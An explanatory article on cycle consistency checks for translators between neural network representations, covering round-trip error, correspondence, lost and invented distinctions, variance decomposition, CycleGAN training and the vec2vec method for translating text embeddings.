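# Cycle consistency checks for translations between neural representations

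## Translating a representation to another network and back

A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Each list, or vector, is a *representation*. It may hold the activations of one internal layer, or it may be an *embedding*, a vector that some networks output so that software can compare texts or images by their vectors. Two networks can give the same answer about a photograph and still represent it with vectors that have no visible similarity. A *translator* is a function, often a single matrix or a small learned network, that maps a vector from one network into the other network's space. A cycle consistency check applies one translator, then a second that runs in the opposite direction, and measures how far the result is from the starting vector.

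A company that switches to a new embedding model would normally have to run its whole archive through that model again. A translator could convert the stored vectors instead, one application suggested in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026). Translation also creates a security risk. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone with only a leaked database of embeddings can translate them into the space of a familiar model and recover information about the underlying documents. *Transformations between deep neural networks* (Bertalan, Dietrich and Kevrekidis, 2020) builds translators to test whether two networks have learned the same thing.

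### Why the vectors differ

Much of the difference between two networks' representations can come from changes to the weights that don't affect what the network computes. Suppose neuron $j$ in a hidden layer computes $h_j = \sigma(u_j \cdot x + c_j)$ from the input $x$, where $u_j$ and $c_j$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The next layer receives the weighted sum $\sum_j v_j h_j$. Because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, renumbering the neurons along with their weights reorders the entries of the representation $(h_1, h_2, \dots)$ without changing the network's behavior. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) attributes a significant part of the redundancy in networks' weights to symmetries of this kind. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes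 another symmetry, which exists whenever $\sigma(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\sigma(z)$ for positive $\alpha$. This holds for the common ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling $u_j$ and $c_j$ while halving $v_j$ then doubles the $j$-th entry of the representation without changing the sum.

CLIP and similar models consist of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that a picture and its caption get a high dot product. Gupta and colleagues point out that the training loss depends only on dot products between vectors of the same model, which don't change if all the image and text vectors are rotated together. A dot product between vectors from different models is therefore not meaningful until someone has fitted a map between the two spaces.

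Accidents of training determine which of these equivalent versions a network learns. Bertalan and colleagues note that changing only the random seed, while keeping the same architecture, data and training algorithm, gives a different learned network, even when the outputs on the training set are practically indistinguishable. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a thesis, gives an example in which an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it) is trained several times from scratch on images of handwritten digits. The narrow layer represents each image with only two numbers, so each run produces a flat map of the digits, and the maps differ from run to run.

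They differ in regular ways, though, which gives a translator a chance of working. The thesis attributes the variation to rotations, reflections and rescaling, and Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, observed that the angles between encodings stay the same when the data and modelling choices do. Gupta and colleagues found that, after they subtracted each model's average vector, a single orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) approximately maps one CLIP-like model's image vectors onto another's. The same matrix, fitted on images alone, also aligned the text vectors.

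Networks can also differ in the size and content of their embeddings. Among the models that Jha and colleagues translate between, some embeddings have 512 entries and others 768. One network may encode information about an input that the other omits, and no translator can recover that information from the other network's embedding.

### The round trip and its error

For an input $s$, network A produces the representation $a(s)$ and network B produces $b(s)$. The translator $f$ goes from A to B, and $g$ goes from B to A. A *round trip* that starts in A takes a representation $x$ to $g(f(x))$, and the *round-trip error* is the distance between $x$ and $g(f(x))$.

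Suppose that both networks describe a photograph with two numbers, and that B happens to store the same information as A turned by a quarter circle, so that $b(s) = (-1, 3)$ whenever $a(s) = (3, 1)$. Let the translators be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (-x_2,\; x_1), \qquad g(y_1, y_2) = (0.9\,y_2,\; -y_1).$$

Here $f$ is exactly right and $g$ shrinks one coordinate by a tenth. The vector $(3, 1)$ maps to $(-1, 3)$ and back to $(2.7, 1)$. This differs from the original by $(-0.3, 0)$, a squared error of 0.09. Starting in B, the vector $(-1, 3)$ maps to $(2.7, 1)$ and back to $(-1, 2.7)$, again with a squared error of 0.09.

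Averaging over many inputs in both directions gives the *cycle consistency loss*:

$$L_{\text{cyc}}(f, g) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\lVert g(f(a(s))) - a(s) \rVert^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\lVert f(g(b(t))) - b(t) \rVert^2 .$$

The inputs $s$ and $t$ have different letters because A and B need not process the same inputs. The formula also doesn't require knowing which vector in one collection corresponds to which in the other. Jha and colleagues use this squared form for text embeddings.

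Both terms matter. If A's vectors had two entries and B's had three, $f$ could append a zero and $g$ could delete the last entry. Every vector from A would then return unchanged, but a round trip from B would turn $(1, 2, 5)$ into $(1, 2, 0)$.

The check predates this work. Kalal, Mikolajczyk and Matas (2010), in *Forward-Backward Error*, used it to catch mistakes in video tracking, where a program follows a point from frame to frame. They ran the tracker forward to the last frame, then backward from where it ended up, and measured how far it finished from the original point. If something hides the point in the later frame, the tracker latches on to a different one, and tracking that one backward usually leads somewhere else. They tested this on a hundred photographs that they had distorted by known amounts, so they knew the true positions. Accepting only points that returned to within one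 pixel kept 95% of the correctly tracked points, and 96% of the accepted points were correct. They also noted that the check fails for trackers whose predictions are reversible by design, because their forward and backward paths always agree, whether or not the tracking is correct. This problem applies at least partly to a translator trained to minimise $L_{\text{cyc}}$, because its training rewards that agreement.

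Cycle consistency has also been used as a training loss. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) trained networks to turn photographs into Monet-like paintings, or horses into zebras, and penalised them when the return network failed to restore the original picture. Their loss has the two terms above but sums absolute rather than squared differences, so each term would be 0.3 in the worked example. They report that one term alone did not constrain the training enough. They trace the idea to decades of forward-backward checks in tracking and to human translators who check their translations by translating them back, including Mark Twain, who did so humorously.

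### Return, correspondence and use

It is easy to read a good round trip as proof of a good translation. Keep the same two networks and replace the translators with

$$f'(x_1, x_2) = (x_2,\; -x_1), \qquad g'(y_1, y_2) = (-y_2,\; y_1),$$

which turn the quarter circle in the wrong direction. Now $(3, 1)$ goes to $(1, -3)$ and returns as exactly $(3, 1)$. The round-trip error is zero, better than before, yet B's own vector for the photograph is $(-1, 3)$, and the translation points the opposite way.

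So whether the vector returns is one question, and whether the translation agrees with B's own vector for the same input is another. The second property is *correspondence*, and its loss is

$$L_{\text{corr}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\lVert f(a(s)) - b(s) \rVert^2 .$$

This time the same $s$ appears on both sides. Bertalan and colleagues define a transformation between networks by correspondence, as an invertible map that sends the first network's activations for each input in the data set to the second network's activations for the same input.

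The remaining question is *function*, or whether B's later layers can use the translated vector correctly. Suppose B's next layer labels a photograph "dog" whenever the second entry is above zero. It would apply that label to both $(-1, 3)$ and $(5, 3)$, which are six units apart. But if B's own vector for another photograph is $(-1, 0.1)$, a translation of $(-1, -0.1)$ is off by only 0.2 and flips the label. Correspondence makes correct function likely, but a small error in some directions may change the output of B's later layers, while a large error in others may have little effect.

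In practice, these checks differ in the data they need. *Paired data* contain both networks' representations of the same inputs, while *unpaired data* contain a separate collection from each network, with no record of which representations match. Measuring round-trip error requires only unpaired data, measuring correspondence requires pairs, and testing function requires either pairs or a task with known answers, such as classifying labelled photographs. The leaked database that Jha and colleagues describe is a realistic unpaired case, since the attacker has neither the documents nor the model that encoded them. Training without pairs requires a substitute for $L_{\text{corr}}$, which usually includes the cycle loss. Researchers still use paired examples after training to test whether the translator works.

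### Measures

Both losses use *squared error*, which can be computed for a round trip or a correspondence. It depends on the scale of the vectors, so a value of 0.09 means little by itself. *Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions. The vectors $(-1, 3)$ and $(-2, 6)$ have a cosine similarity of 1 and a squared error of 10.

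Another test of a translation ranks a pool of B's vectors by their similarity to the translated $a(s)$. *Top-1 retrieval accuracy* is the share of inputs for which the true counterpart $b(s)$ ranks first. *Mean rank* is the average position of the true counterpart; 1 is ideal, and random guessing gives about half the pool size. Jha and colleagues report both metrics and mean cosine similarity, using pools of 8,192 texts. From the embedding model Granite to another called GTR, their translator reached a cosine similarity of 0.80, a top-1 accuracy of 0.99 and a mean rank of 1.19. Without translation, the values were −0.03, 0.00 and about 4,169.

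Their results also show why one measure is not enough. Their translations from GTR to a model called E5 had a cosine similarity of 0.83 and a top-1 accuracy of 0.84. A rival method, which was given the candidate vectors and only had to match them, also had a cosine similarity of 0.83, but its top-1 accuracy was 0.00 and its mean rank was 3,888, hardly better than chance. Presumably E5's vectors for unrelated texts point in much the same direction, so almost any of them will have a high cosine similarity to the target. Mean rank reveals rare but large misses. From a third model, GTE, to E5, top-1 accuracy was 0.99 but mean rank was 5.19, so the few texts that missed first place must have ranked hundreds of places down on average.

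*Fraction of variance explained* puts squared error on a fixed scale. For round trips that start in A it is

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(f(a(s))) - a(s) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a(s) - \bar a \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average of A's representations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use the same formula for vectors that travel through written text and back. A value of 1 means perfect return, and 0 is what one would get by ignoring the input and always answering with the average. If the representations in the worked example had a variance of 4.5, a mean squared error of 0.09 would give 0.98.

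### How far apart the answers can lie

Round-trip and correspondence scores also disagree in trained systems, not only in constructed cases like the backwards quarter turn. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of each of three image models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a vector as a handful of active features and then rebuilds the vector from them. To translate, they encoded with one model's autoencoder and decoded with another's. When they trained the autoencoders with no link between the models, the variance-explained score ($R^2$) for correspondence was 0.000. A loss on matched pairs raised it to 0.466. However, the version trained on pairs had the lowest round-trip score, 0.121, while every other version they measured scored between 0.4 and 0.6.

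A likely reason is that the round trip encodes in A, decodes in B, encodes in B and decodes in A. If B's autoencoder recovers whatever features its decoder receives, the two middle steps cancel, and the original vector is recovered whether or not A's twelfth feature has anything to do with B's twelfth. Training on the cycle loss did not fix this. The cycle-trained version scored 0.072 on a combined measure of translation quality, compared with 0.137 with no link and 0.728 with pairs. It is unclear how far these results apply to translators of other designs, but they show that round-trip error is not a reliable measure of correspondence in general.

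In *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) trained a single network to encode recorded human movements from two formats into the same internal space. One format described each frame in full, and the other contained only joint rotations. Each had its own input and output stage. If the sharing worked, both formats would give a movement the same internal vector, and no further translation would be necessary. When the network was trained with a cycle loss but no paired examples, the vector from one format retrieved its counterpart among 4,384 candidates in 0.09–0.16% of cases, compared with 0.023% by chance. Without the cycle loss the figure was 0.16–1.64%, so the loss did not help here.

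Yet the two sets of vectors were closely related, and the cycle loss had made the relation more regular, although it was still not the intended one. After the researchers fitted a rotation on 20,942 matched movements, retrieval from the cycle-trained network rose to about 94%, compared with roughly 79–83% for the network without the cycle loss. The fitting itself accounts for part of this accuracy, since the same procedure reached about 37% on untrained, random encoders.

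Training with 64 matched movements raised retrieval without any fitted map to 88–90%, an improvement that round trips had not produced. When the researchers then passed vectors from the rotation format to the full format's output stage, the reconstructed joints were 74–80 mm from their true positions, compared with 43–44 mm for the full format's own vectors. Some of the gap may come from information that the rotation format never contained. A further linear correction closed little of the gap.

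## What round-trip error says about lost and invented distinctions

When a vector comes back changed, the outward translator may have discarded information, or the return translator may have decoded its input incorrectly. The error alone doesn't show which happened, but a further test that needs no paired data can.

The translator $f$ *loses a distinction* if $f(x) = f(x')$ for two different vectors $x$ and $x'$ that A produces. An *invented distinction* is detail in a translation that the source vector did not determine. Suppose B represents two inputs by the same vector $y$, while A represents them by different vectors. Then $y$ does not determine which of A's vectors is correct, and if $g(y)$ equals one of them, $g$ has invented the distinction. Checking for loss requires only $f$ and A's vectors, but checking for invention requires comparing how both networks represent the same inputs.

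If $g(f(x)) = x$ for every vector $x$ that A produces, then $g$ is a *left inverse* of $f$, and $f$ keeps every distinction between those vectors. If $f$ had merged two different vectors $x$ and $x'$, $g$ would return the same output for both, so it would fail to recover at least one of them. If instead $f(g(y)) = y$ for every vector $y$ that B produces, then $g$ is a *right inverse* of $f$. In that case $g$ loses nothing, and $f$ can produce every vector that B uses. The earlier translator that appended a zero has a left inverse but no right inverse.

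For this reason de Bézenac, Ayed and Gallinari (2019), in *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation*, write cycle consistency as two separate conditions, one for each side's data. Each condition may fail on cases of zero probability, so vectors that a network never produces don't count. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, similarly conclude that two representations hold the same information about a task only if *stitching* works in both directions. Stitching feeds one network's representation through a translator into another network's later layers. In their example, a single layer is itself a translator from its input to its output, but a translator back will probably fail if the layer discards information.

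Comparisons between brains and networks raise the same issue. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) scores how well a model's units predict recorded neurons and, separately, how well the neurons predict each unit. It then repeats the analysis on the 20% of units that the neurons predict best and on the 20% that they predict worst.

### Dogs, wolves and cats

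Suppose A has separate vectors for dogs, wolves and cats, while B has one vector for all canines and one for cats. The correct $f$ sends both dog and wolf to canine. The return translator $g$ has to send canine to some vector, which in this example is dog.

| Start | After one translation | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| A: dog | canine | dog |
| A: wolf | canine | dog |
| A: cat | cat | cat |
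| B: canine | dog | canine |
| B: cat | cat | cat |

On the round trip from A, only "wolf" changes, coming back as "dog". This shows that $f$ merged two animals and that $g$ added a detail that "canine" did not contain. Everything from B comes back unchanged, because $f$ removes the detail that $g$ added when it turned "canine" into "dog". Only a round trip that starts in the finer representation therefore reveals the lost and invented distinctions. That trip must also include a wolf, and if wolves are rare, they will barely affect the average error.

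Often neither network makes finer distinctions everywhere. Suppose B also separates kittens from adult cats, A does not, and $f$ sends cat to adult cat. On the round trip from A, wolf still returns as dog and cat returns correctly. On the round trip from B, canine returns correctly, but kitten maps to cat and returns as adult cat. Running only the trip from A would therefore reveal the lost distinction between wolves and dogs but miss the one between kittens and adult cats.

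These examples assume that $f$ sends each animal to the right place. Zero round-trip error would not prove this, as the backwards quarter turn showed. De Bézenac and colleagues note that when the data consist of separate points, any pairing is invertible.

With B's original two vectors, however, even a correct $f$ fails the round trip from A, because B cannot represent the difference between a dog and a wolf. The error then reflects a real difference between the networks, and training to reduce it towards zero can make the translation worse. Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented CycleGAN*, observe that cycle-trained image translators learn an arbitrary one-to-one mapping when the real relation is more complicated. *An Asymmetric Cycle-Consistency Loss for Dealing with Many-to-One Mappings in Image Translation* (2020), a study of thigh MR scans, describes how the cycle loss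 forces the forward network to leave unwanted traces of the original image in its output so that the return network can reconstruct the original. The study proposes a loss that treats the two directions differently.

A failed trip from A doesn't prove that B is coarser, either, because B might have a wolf vector that $f$ never produces. The trip from B would reveal this, since that vector could not come back. Suppose both collections are finite, $f$ maps A's vectors only to vectors that B uses, and $g$ maps B's vectors only to vectors that A uses. Then if some trips from A fail but every trip from B succeeds, B has fewer vectors than A, and every such $f$ must merge at least two of A's vectors.

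### How much of the error belongs to each translator

A round trip rarely returns a real representation exactly, so it is more useful to ask how much of the error each translator causes. *Analyzing multimodal probability measures with autoencoders* (Lelièvre, Pigeon and colleagues, 2023) derives this for autoencoders that summarise the configurations of molecules. The encoder corresponds to $f$ and the decoder to $g$, and the algebra is the same for translators.

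Take a deterministic $f$, and let

$$r(y) = \mathbb{E}[\,x \mid f(x) = y\,]$$

be the average of all the vectors from A that $f$ sends to $y$. The round-trip difference is then a sum of two parts:

$$x - g(f(x)) = \big[x - r(f(x))\big] + \big[r(f(x)) - g(f(x))\big].$$

Squaring the length of this sum gives the squared length of each part plus twice their dot product. Among vectors that share the same $f(x)$, the second bracket is constant, and the first averages to zero because $r$ is the mean of the group. The dot product therefore averages to zero as well, which leaves

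$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x - g(f(x))\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert x - r(f(x))\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert r(f(x)) - g(f(x))\rVert^2 .$$

The first term on the right is the variance of $x$ that remains given $f(x)$. It reflects information that $f$ has lost, so no choice of $g$ can reduce it. The second term is the squared difference between the output of $g$ and the best possible output. This error comes from $g$ and disappears when $g = r$.

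Suppose A stores a dog as 0, a wolf as 4 and a cat as −4, and 60% of the animals are dogs, 20% wolves and 20% cats. Three quarters of the canines are dogs, so $r(\text{canine}) = 1$. The variance among canines is $\tfrac34 \cdot 1^2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 3^2 = 3$, or 2.4 per animal, because canines make up 80% of the total. Returning 0 instead of 1 adds 1 to the squared error for each canine, or 0.8 per animal, which brings the total to 3.2. A direct count gives the same total, because a fifth of the animals are wolves and each comes back 4 units off, so the error is $0.2 \cdot 4^2 = 3.2$.

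The variance across all the animals is 6.4, so the fraction of variance explained is $1 - 3.2/6.4 = 0.5$. The best possible return translator would reach only $1 - 2.4/6.4 = 0.625$. That ceiling depends on $f$ alone, so it measures what $f$ preserves better than the score obtained with a particular $g$.

The best return, 1, is not the vector of any animal. Squared error favours such blends, and the "fault of $g$" in the formula measures only how far $g$'s output is from the blend. If A's later layers can handle a dog but not a mixture of dog and wolf, the translator with the higher error may be more useful. The lost term has a similar limitation, because it measures a distinction by the distance between A's vectors. If A stored a wolf as 0.1, merging it with the dogs would add almost nothing to the error, even if A's output depended on the difference.

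### Fitting a new return translator

The average $r$ is usually unknown, but we can estimate it by freezing $f$ and passing a large collection of A's vectors through it. We then fit a new return map $\hat r$ to the pairs $(f(x), x)$ by minimising squared error, and measure its error on held-out vectors. If $\hat r$ does much better than $g$, then $g$ caused much of the round-trip error. If a flexible $\hat r$ fitted on plenty of data does no better, $f$ has probably lost the information.

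Every pair comes from A's vectors and the output of $f$, so B's representation of the same inputs isn't needed. In the animal example, refitting would move the return for canine from 0 to 1, and the error would fall from 3.2 to 2.4 and stay there. One can find out what $g$ loses by doing the same with the pairs $(g(y), y)$, starting from B's vectors.

Apart from sampling error in the measurement, the error of $\hat r$ is an upper bound on the lost variance, because no return map has a lower expected error than $r$. The improvement of $\hat r$ over $g$ is likewise a lower bound on the error due to $g$ itself.

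How tight the bound is depends on the kind of return map. Suppose that A's representation is a single number, equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and that $f$ cubes it. Taking the cube root recovers every value, so $f$ loses nothing. But the best linear return map leaves about 11% of the variance unexplained, so someone who tried only linear maps would wrongly conclude that $f$ had lost information. Almudévar and Ortega generalise this with *usable information*, which is how much a representation improves the predictions of a chosen family of models. Two representations can differ under a restricted family but be equivalent under a more flexible one. A claim that $f$ lost something should therefore name the family of return maps that failed to recover it.

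Too much flexibility causes the opposite problem on the vectors used for fitting. Lelièvre and colleagues point out that even when an encoder outputs one number, a decoder could in principle trace a curve that fills the whole space, and so reproduce the training points without learning anything general. They still recommend making decoders more complex than encoders, because a simple decoder may approximate $r$ badly. In a demonstration on a two-dimensional energy landscape, one of their networks had two hidden layers of 5 units in the encoder and two of 20 in the decoder. They trained on 10,000 points and stopped when the error on another 10,000 no longer fell.

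A low error after refitting shows that the information is present somewhere in $f(x)$, but not that B's later layers can use it, since a fitted map may pick up signals too faint to affect those layers.

### Translators that sample

The split above assumed that the same vector always gets the same translation. Some translators draw their output at random instead. In the motion network that Brito and colleagues trained, the encoder produces a mean and a variance for each entry and then samples a vector from that distribution. If $\tilde x$ is what returns on one trip, and $m(x)$ and $V(x)$ are the mean and covariance of the returns over many trips from the same $x$, then

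$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - \tilde x\rVert^2 \,\big|\, x\big] = \lVert x - m(x)\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr} V(x),$$

where the trace $\operatorname{tr} V(x)$ adds up the variances of the individual entries. A round trip that is exactly right on average, with $m(x) = x$, still has an error equal to the variance of the sampling.

Brito and colleagues consider a case where each entry of the internal vector comes back with independent noise of standard deviation $\eta$. The residual is $\eta^2$ per entry, or 0.64 per vector with $\eta = 0.1$ and the 64 entries their network uses, even though the translation has no systematic error. A trip that begins and ends with the movement itself includes two random encodings, so its error is $2\eta^2/(1-\eta^2)$ per entry, twice the error of encoding and decoding once within a single format. One can separate noise from bias by repeating the trip many times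 from the same vector and comparing the average return with the starting point.

But the variance isn't always harmless noise. Suppose $g$ now maps canine back to dog three times out of four and to wolf otherwise, matching the true proportions. The table compares this with the two deterministic choices.

| Return for "canine" | Mean squared error | Fraction of variance explained | Animals returned correctly |
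|---|---|---|---|
| Always dog | 3.2 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Average canine | 2.4 | 0.625 | 20% |
| Dog or wolf, three to one | 4.8 | 0.25 | 70% |

The random version has the worst squared error, yet it is the only one that returns the right mixture of dogs, wolves and cats. The reason for its score becomes clear from a version of the split that allows both translators to sample. *Benign Autoencoders* (2022) notes that the best decoder is still the conditional average when the encoder is random. If $y$ is the translation that $f$ actually drew, the same algebra gives

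$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \tilde x\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x|y]\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbb{E}[x|y] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde x|y]\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \tilde x - \mathbb{E}[\tilde x|y]\rVert^2 .$$

The three terms are the information that $f$ loses, the bias of the return translation, and the noise that $g$ adds. For canines, the random $g$ has an error of 3 + 0 + 3 = 6, while always returning a dog has an error of 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. A return translator that samples faithfully from everything compatible with $y$ always has exactly twice the error of one that returns the average. The refitting test still applies as long as the pairs contain the sampled $y$. Any detail that $f$ blurs with its own noise then counts as lost.

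Comparing whole collections instead of individual vectors would hide all of this. Chakrabarty and Das (2022), in *On Translation and Reconstruction Guarantees of the Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks*, restate the cycle loss as the difference between the distribution of the original data and the distribution of the data after the round trip. This version is weaker for detecting lost distinctions, although they call it a stronger notion of the loss. The random $g$ would have zero loss on the round trip from A while getting 30% of the animals wrong.

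Training on the ordinary cycle loss tends to remove the randomness from translations. Almahairi and colleagues explain that when every random translation of a vector must lead back to that vector, the translators learn to ignore their noise and become roughly one-to-one. They instead send an extra code with the translation, holding whatever the translation leaves out. A wolf would become "canine" plus a code meaning "the wild kind", and could return as a wolf. Translations can then vary and still return accurately, but the round-trip error no longer measures what B's representation preserves. Measuring that requires fitting a return map that doesn't receive the code.

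### Errors in detail that nobody needs

One could object that most round-trip error doesn't matter. If the only task is to tell canines from cats, a wolf's representation can come back as a dog's without affecting the result, and a large error may come entirely from such changes.

The objection is correct for a fixed task, and Almudévar and Ortega make it precise. They prove that if two representations hold the same information about a task, they also hold the same information about any coarser task, meaning one whose answer follows from the answer to the first. For example, two representations that hold the same information about whether an animal is a dog, a wolf or a cat must also hold the same information about whether it is a canine or a cat, but the reverse need not hold. The most demanding task is to reconstruct the input, and representations that hold the same information about that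 task do so for every task whose answer the input determines.

If the round trip is perfect, so that $g(f(x)) = x$, anything one can compute from $x$ one can also compute from $f(x)$ by applying $g$ first. An imperfect round trip does not show which tasks have suffered.

One can check this without paired data by running A's later layers on both $x$ and $g(f(x))$ and comparing the outputs. The wolf's round trip would change the output of a network that decides whether an animal is safe to approach, but not the output of one that labels images as canine or cat. A changed output can also come from a poor $g$, or from a blended vector unlike those A's later layers were trained on, so it is worth repeating the comparison with a refitted $g$. Almudévar and Ortega score stitching in a related way, dividing the stitched network's accuracy by that of the network whose later layers it uses. They take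 the lower of the two directions' scores as the overall score, so that success in one direction cannot make up for failure in the other.

The objection is much weaker when nobody knows the tasks in advance. A company that translates its archive of embeddings can't predict every search its users will make, and some users may need to find wolves specifically. Small errors can also matter, even though some large ones are harmless. If A's vectors for dogs and wolves lie close together, losing the difference produces a small error whether or not the task depends on it.

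## Learning a translation without matched examples

If nobody has both networks' vectors for the same inputs, there is no correct output to train $f$ on. One can still require that the translations, taken together, look like B's own vectors. This is *distribution matching*, and it usually relies on a *discriminator*, a second network that learns to tell real vectors from translated ones. Let $D_B(y)$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $y$ is real. Training adjusts $D_B$ to raise

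$$L_{\text{GAN}}(f, D_B) = \mathbb{E}_t \log D_B(b(t)) + \mathbb{E}_s \log\big(1 - D_B(f(a(s)))\big)$$

and adjusts $f$ to lower it. Researchers call this an *adversarial* loss, and two networks that compete in this way a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

The loss never compares a translation with the correct one for its input. Zhu and colleagues point out that a large enough network could map the inputs to any random permutation of the target images, and the outputs would still have the same distribution. Dhimoila and colleagues found this weakness in their trained autoencoders, where matching distributions did not align the representations of individual inputs.

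### What the cycle loss removes

Suppose both networks represent each input by one number, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct translation leaves the number unchanged. Here are four candidates for $f$:

| Translator | Outputs distributed like B's? | Variance explained by the best return |
|---|---|---|
| Leave $x$ unchanged | yes | 1 |
| Reverse: $1 - x$ | yes | 1 |
| Double $x$ and drop the whole part | yes | 0.25 |
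| Always answer 0.5 | no | 0 |

The doubling translator turns both 0.2 and 0.7 into 0.4. Its outputs are spread evenly, so no discriminator can distinguish them from B's numbers. But the best $g$ can do with 0.4 is return the average, 0.45, which matches neither input, so the cycle loss penalises this translator whatever $g$ does. Zhu and colleagues added the loss to narrow the choice of maps, reasoning that $f$ and $g$ should be one-to-one and inverses of each other.

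The loss also rules out pairs of translators that do not undo each other. If $f$ leaves numbers unchanged and $g$ reverses them, each matches its target distribution, but 0.2 becomes 0.8 after a round trip. If both $f$ and $g$ reverse the numbers, however, they fully satisfy both losses. *L0-Norm-Based CycleGAN for Unpaired Brain CT-to-MR Synthesis* (2026) therefore claims too much when it says that the cycle term resolves the ambiguity over which MR image belongs to a given CT scan. The term excludes maps that send different scans to the same image, but it still allows one-to-one maps that match scans with the wrong images.

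In theory, distribution matching already excludes the last translator in the table, but Zhu and colleagues found that adversarial training alone often ends in *mode collapse*, where every input gets the same output. The cycle loss alone is not enough either, since a translator that copies its input unchanged has no round-trip error, yet its output need not resemble the target. They compared the options on the task of turning street photographs into maps that label each pixel as road, car, building and so on. The last column below shows the average overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class.

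| Training | Pixels labelled correctly | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle loss alone | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial loss alone | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Both | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Matched pairs | 0.85 | 0.32 |

The 0.53 is misleading because the adversarially trained network produced the same map for every photograph. Street scenes are presumably similar enough for one map to get half the pixels right. The overlap score shows more clearly how much the cycle loss helped and how far the result fell short of training on matched pairs. Even the full system sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings.

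### How vec2vec works

Jha and colleagues carried this approach over from images to text embeddings in a system called vec2vec. Each embedding model gets an input adapter, which maps its vectors into a shared *latent space*, and an output adapter, which maps latent vectors back to that model's own format. A single network, the backbone $T$, sits between the adapters and processes the vectors from both models. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the input adapters and $q_A$ and $q_B$ the output adapters, then

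$$f = q_B \circ T \circ p_A, \qquad g = q_A \circ T \circ p_B,$$

where the rightmost function acts first. The same parts also give two maps that lead back to the starting model without visiting the other one:

$$R_A = q_A \circ T \circ p_A, \qquad R_B = q_B \circ T \circ p_B .$$

The *adversarial loss* works at two levels:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = L_{\text{GAN}}(f, D_B) + L_{\text{GAN}}(g, D_A) + L_{\text{GAN}}(T \circ p_A, D_A^{\ell}) + L_{\text{GAN}}(T \circ p_B, D_B^{\ell}).$$

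The first two terms push translations to resemble the target model's real embeddings. The other two apply discriminators to the latent vectors and are meant to give a text the same latent vector whichever model encoded it.

The *reconstruction loss* requires that a vector survive the trip into the latent space and back to its own model:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}_s \lVert R_A(a(s)) - a(s)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_t \lVert R_B(b(t)) - b(t)\rVert^2 .$$

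Reconstruction and the latent discriminators would together be enough for a correct translation if both worked perfectly on every text. If $T(p_A(a(s))) = T(p_B(b(s)))$, applying $q_B$ to both sides gives $f(a(s)) = R_B(b(s))$, which equals $b(s)$ if reconstruction is perfect. But the discriminators only compare the two collections of latent vectors, so they can't check that the two vectors for one text coincide.

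The *cycle loss* is the $L_{\text{cyc}}$ defined earlier. Jha and colleagues describe it as an unsupervised stand-in for training on matched pairs.

The last loss concerns geometry. They call it *vector space preservation*, and its purpose is to keep the relations between embeddings intact. For batches of $n$ vectors $x_i$ from A and $y_i$ from B, a formula that does this is

$$L_{\text{geo}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\big(x_i \cdot x_j - f(x_i)\cdot f(x_j)\big)^2 + \big(y_i \cdot y_j - g(y_i)\cdot g(y_j)\big)^2\Big].$$

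The formula printed in the paper instead compares $x_i \cdot x_j$ with $g(y_i) \cdot g(y_j)$. In unpaired batches, $x_i$ and $y_i$ come from unrelated texts, so this formula would reward making all the translated dot products equal. The intended formula is presumably something like the version above.

Training combines the four losses, with weights $\lambda$ that the researcher has to choose:

$$\min_{f,\,g}\;\max_{D}\;\; L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{gen}}\big(\lambda_{\text{rec}} L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_{\text{cyc}} L_{\text{cyc}} + \lambda_{\text{geo}} L_{\text{geo}}\big).$$

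The backwards quarter turn shows why combining the losses can work where the separate losses don't. It preserves every dot product and returns every vector to where it started, so neither the geometry loss nor the cycle loss penalises it. But its translations point the opposite way from B's vectors, so if most of B's vectors have a positive second entry, a discriminator will detect that most of the translations have a negative one. The geometry loss limits the choice roughly to rotations and reflections, and the adversarial loss then favours those that place A's cloud of vectors on top of B's. This works only if the cloud is lopsided enough to fit in just one way.

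### What vec2vec achieved

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on embeddings of two million short passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. One model encoded the first million and the other encoded the second million, so the two models had no passages in common. They tested the translators on paired embeddings of 65,536 other passages, in pools of 8,192.

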